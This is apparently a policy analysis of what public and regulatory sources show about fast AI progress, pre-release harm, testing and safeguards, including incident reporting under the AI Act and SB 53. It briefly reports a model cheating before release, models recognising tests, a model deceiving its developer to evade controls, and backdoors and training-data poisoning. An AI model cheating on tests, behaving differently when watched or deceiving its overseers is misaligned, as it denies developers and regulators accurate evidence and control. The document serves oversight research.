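| Pace | Direct: growth in the ECI | Direct: growth in time horizons | Direct: yearly gains on benchmarks | Direct: time horizons, taken from METR | Direct: task complexity doubling every four to seven months | None: it has discussed the subject but published no evidence |
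| Market-entry | Indirect: most of OpenAI's research computing goes on work other than final training runs | Direct: investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | None: its incident data rarely include laboratories | Indirect: companies' internal systems are ahead of their products | Direct: brief on the same break-in | None: the companies' answers are confidential |
| Testing | None: it does not test for dangerous tendencies | Direct: cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol before release | None: a blank could mean private tests or no tests | Direct: models that recognise tests | Indirect: companies disclose limited test data | None: evaluations are a work area, without published results |
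| Safeguard | None: no data on protections | None: time horizons do not measure protections | Direct: Grok's failure after an update | Indirect: attack rates shortly after release | Indirect: one break-in, with safeguards switched off | None: only second-hand reports of members' concerns |

The pace premise has five direct marks, but they probably rest on no more than three independent lines of evidence. The Safety Report took its figure from METR, and the AI Index relies on public leaderboards and developers' announcements. The UN panel analyses existing research, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

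Both pieces of direct evidence on the market-entry premise come from one event, and the UN panel relied on METR's investigation of it. One event is enough to show that a model can cause harm before anyone can buy it, but not how often this happens, which lawmakers would want to know before extending the AI Act's duties to development.

No source has direct evidence on the compute premise, because none publishes both a model's training compute and test results for its most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI comes closest. The AI Office could combine the two for models on the European market.

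The safeguard premise depends on a single direct case, in which the developer itself weakened the protections. In the second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that evidence on safeguards is lacking partly because companies develop and release models so quickly that it is hard to test protections under realistic conditions. Fast progress therefore counts against the pace premise and also makes the safeguard premise harder to check.

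### What hardly anyone records

Models that companies never announce are missing from every public source. Even the "unreleased" category in the AI Index covers only models that researchers know about but that only the developer or chosen partners can use. This gap affects the pace premise as well as the market-entry premise, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggested.

None of the public sources regularly measures how well developers protect their systems from theft and sabotage. A thief with a copy of a closed model could remove its safeguards by training it further, just as users of open-weight models can. A saboteur could insert a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Testers who did not know the trigger would probably miss it.

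Research cited in the second Key Update found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it produce undesired outputs in response to specific prompts. Some of this research suggests that larger models are no harder to attack. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had established whether attackers could tamper with a model's development in practice, and that some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. Outsiders cannot judge whether those researchers are right without knowing how good the measures are.

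Evidence of misuse comes largely from AI companies that monitor their own users. In November 2025 one developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking into a target, a figure outsiders could not have produced. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with a developer, so reported misuse could fall because they had switched to these models.

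A regulator with a complete list of attacks would still need to know what tools the attackers had used. Bengio and colleagues quote a finding by security researchers that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87 per cent in a year, but they judge that AI made only a limited contribution to the wider rise in such attacks. Better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks.

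In biology, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols, but that score does not show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. Researchers measure this help through *uplift studies*, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, for example. Laws and treaties on weapons restrict these experiments, so researchers often substitute similar but harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

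Early uplift studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that were soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues also describe a later study, from Anthropic's own documentation, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had funded another study but had not reported results when the Safety Report came out. Without an independent study in a physical laboratory, nobody can say how much high scores on biology questions should worry a regulator.

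Specialised biology tools add to the difficulty. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both high-risk and freely available. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 tools. This is weaker evidence against the safeguard premise than it might seem, because the premise concerns protections that someone has judged adequate, and most of these tools have none.

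The sources also cover some places badly, and most benchmarks are in English. In one study, models answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States correctly, but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. An evaluation in 83 languages found that models did much worse in languages with little online text. A safeguard that works well in an English test may therefore fail elsewhere.

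In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI, so these regions may have fewer incidents. Fewer people there record incidents, and the main incident database favours English-language news. Officials therefore cannot tell whether a low count reflects little harm or little reporting.

The UN panel is better placed than the other sources to notice missing data. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists members from Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, among other countries. But the panel analyses existing research, so its members can't collect the missing data themselves.

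### Reports that go to officials first

Evidence on several of these gaps is starting to reach officials or outside researchers under rules and arrangements less than two years old, but the public sees little of it.

| Source | Who sees the data | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident reports under the AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
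| Critical safety incident reports under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services; the Legislature receives an anonymised annual summary | Reports since January 2026; first summary due on 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use under SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| Risk forecasts under the EU code of practice | The AI Office; the public may see a summary | Signatories' commitments date from August 2025 |
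| Evaluators working inside companies | The evaluators; the public sees what the company clears | METR began at Anthropic in August 2026 |

The AI Act's incident reports could provide the best evidence on the safeguard premise, because they should describe failures after release. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. If staff stop a dangerous agent before it causes harm, the company may not have to report it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty to report covers incidents during testing, and the EU panel doesn't receive the reports automatically.

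California's SB 53 has a similar limit. It counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state might not hear of a stolen model until someone was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so deception is probably the only ground on which OpenAI would have had to report it to California.

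The quarterly summaries of internal use come closer to covering the unreleased models that public lists miss, but they contain each company's own assessment, which outsiders cannot read. Legislators could use the anonymised annual summary of incidents to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but perhaps not whether several involved the same model.

The code of practice produces a different kind of evidence. Each signatory defines tiers of systemic risk for its models and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. These forecasts are useful because companies make them before the event, as RAND's method requires of planners. If a company expected to reach a new tier in 2029 and did so in 2027, the AI Office would have evidence against the pace premise from a source with inside knowledge.

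One early arrival could be bad luck. If six companies each gave a date they thought they had an even chance of beating, and their errors were independent, the chance that all six would beat their dates is 1 in 64. The errors probably would not be independent, since companies read the same research and buy chips from the same suppliers. Companies also set their own tiers, so the Office cannot easily compare them, and Meta has not signed the code.

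Evaluators inside companies can study what the other sources miss, including unreleased models and the security around them. But no law requires a company to admit such evaluators, and outsiders have to rely on the evaluators' judgement, as with METR's work at Anthropic. The AI Office might also have to rely on it unless it demands the same data.

METR also produces the time-horizon estimates, co-wrote an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and has a current or former staff member on the EU panel. If it becomes the usual evaluator inside the large companies, officials will have better evidence, but more of it will come from one organisation. A company could give regulators an independent check by inviting a second team to run its own tests on the same models.
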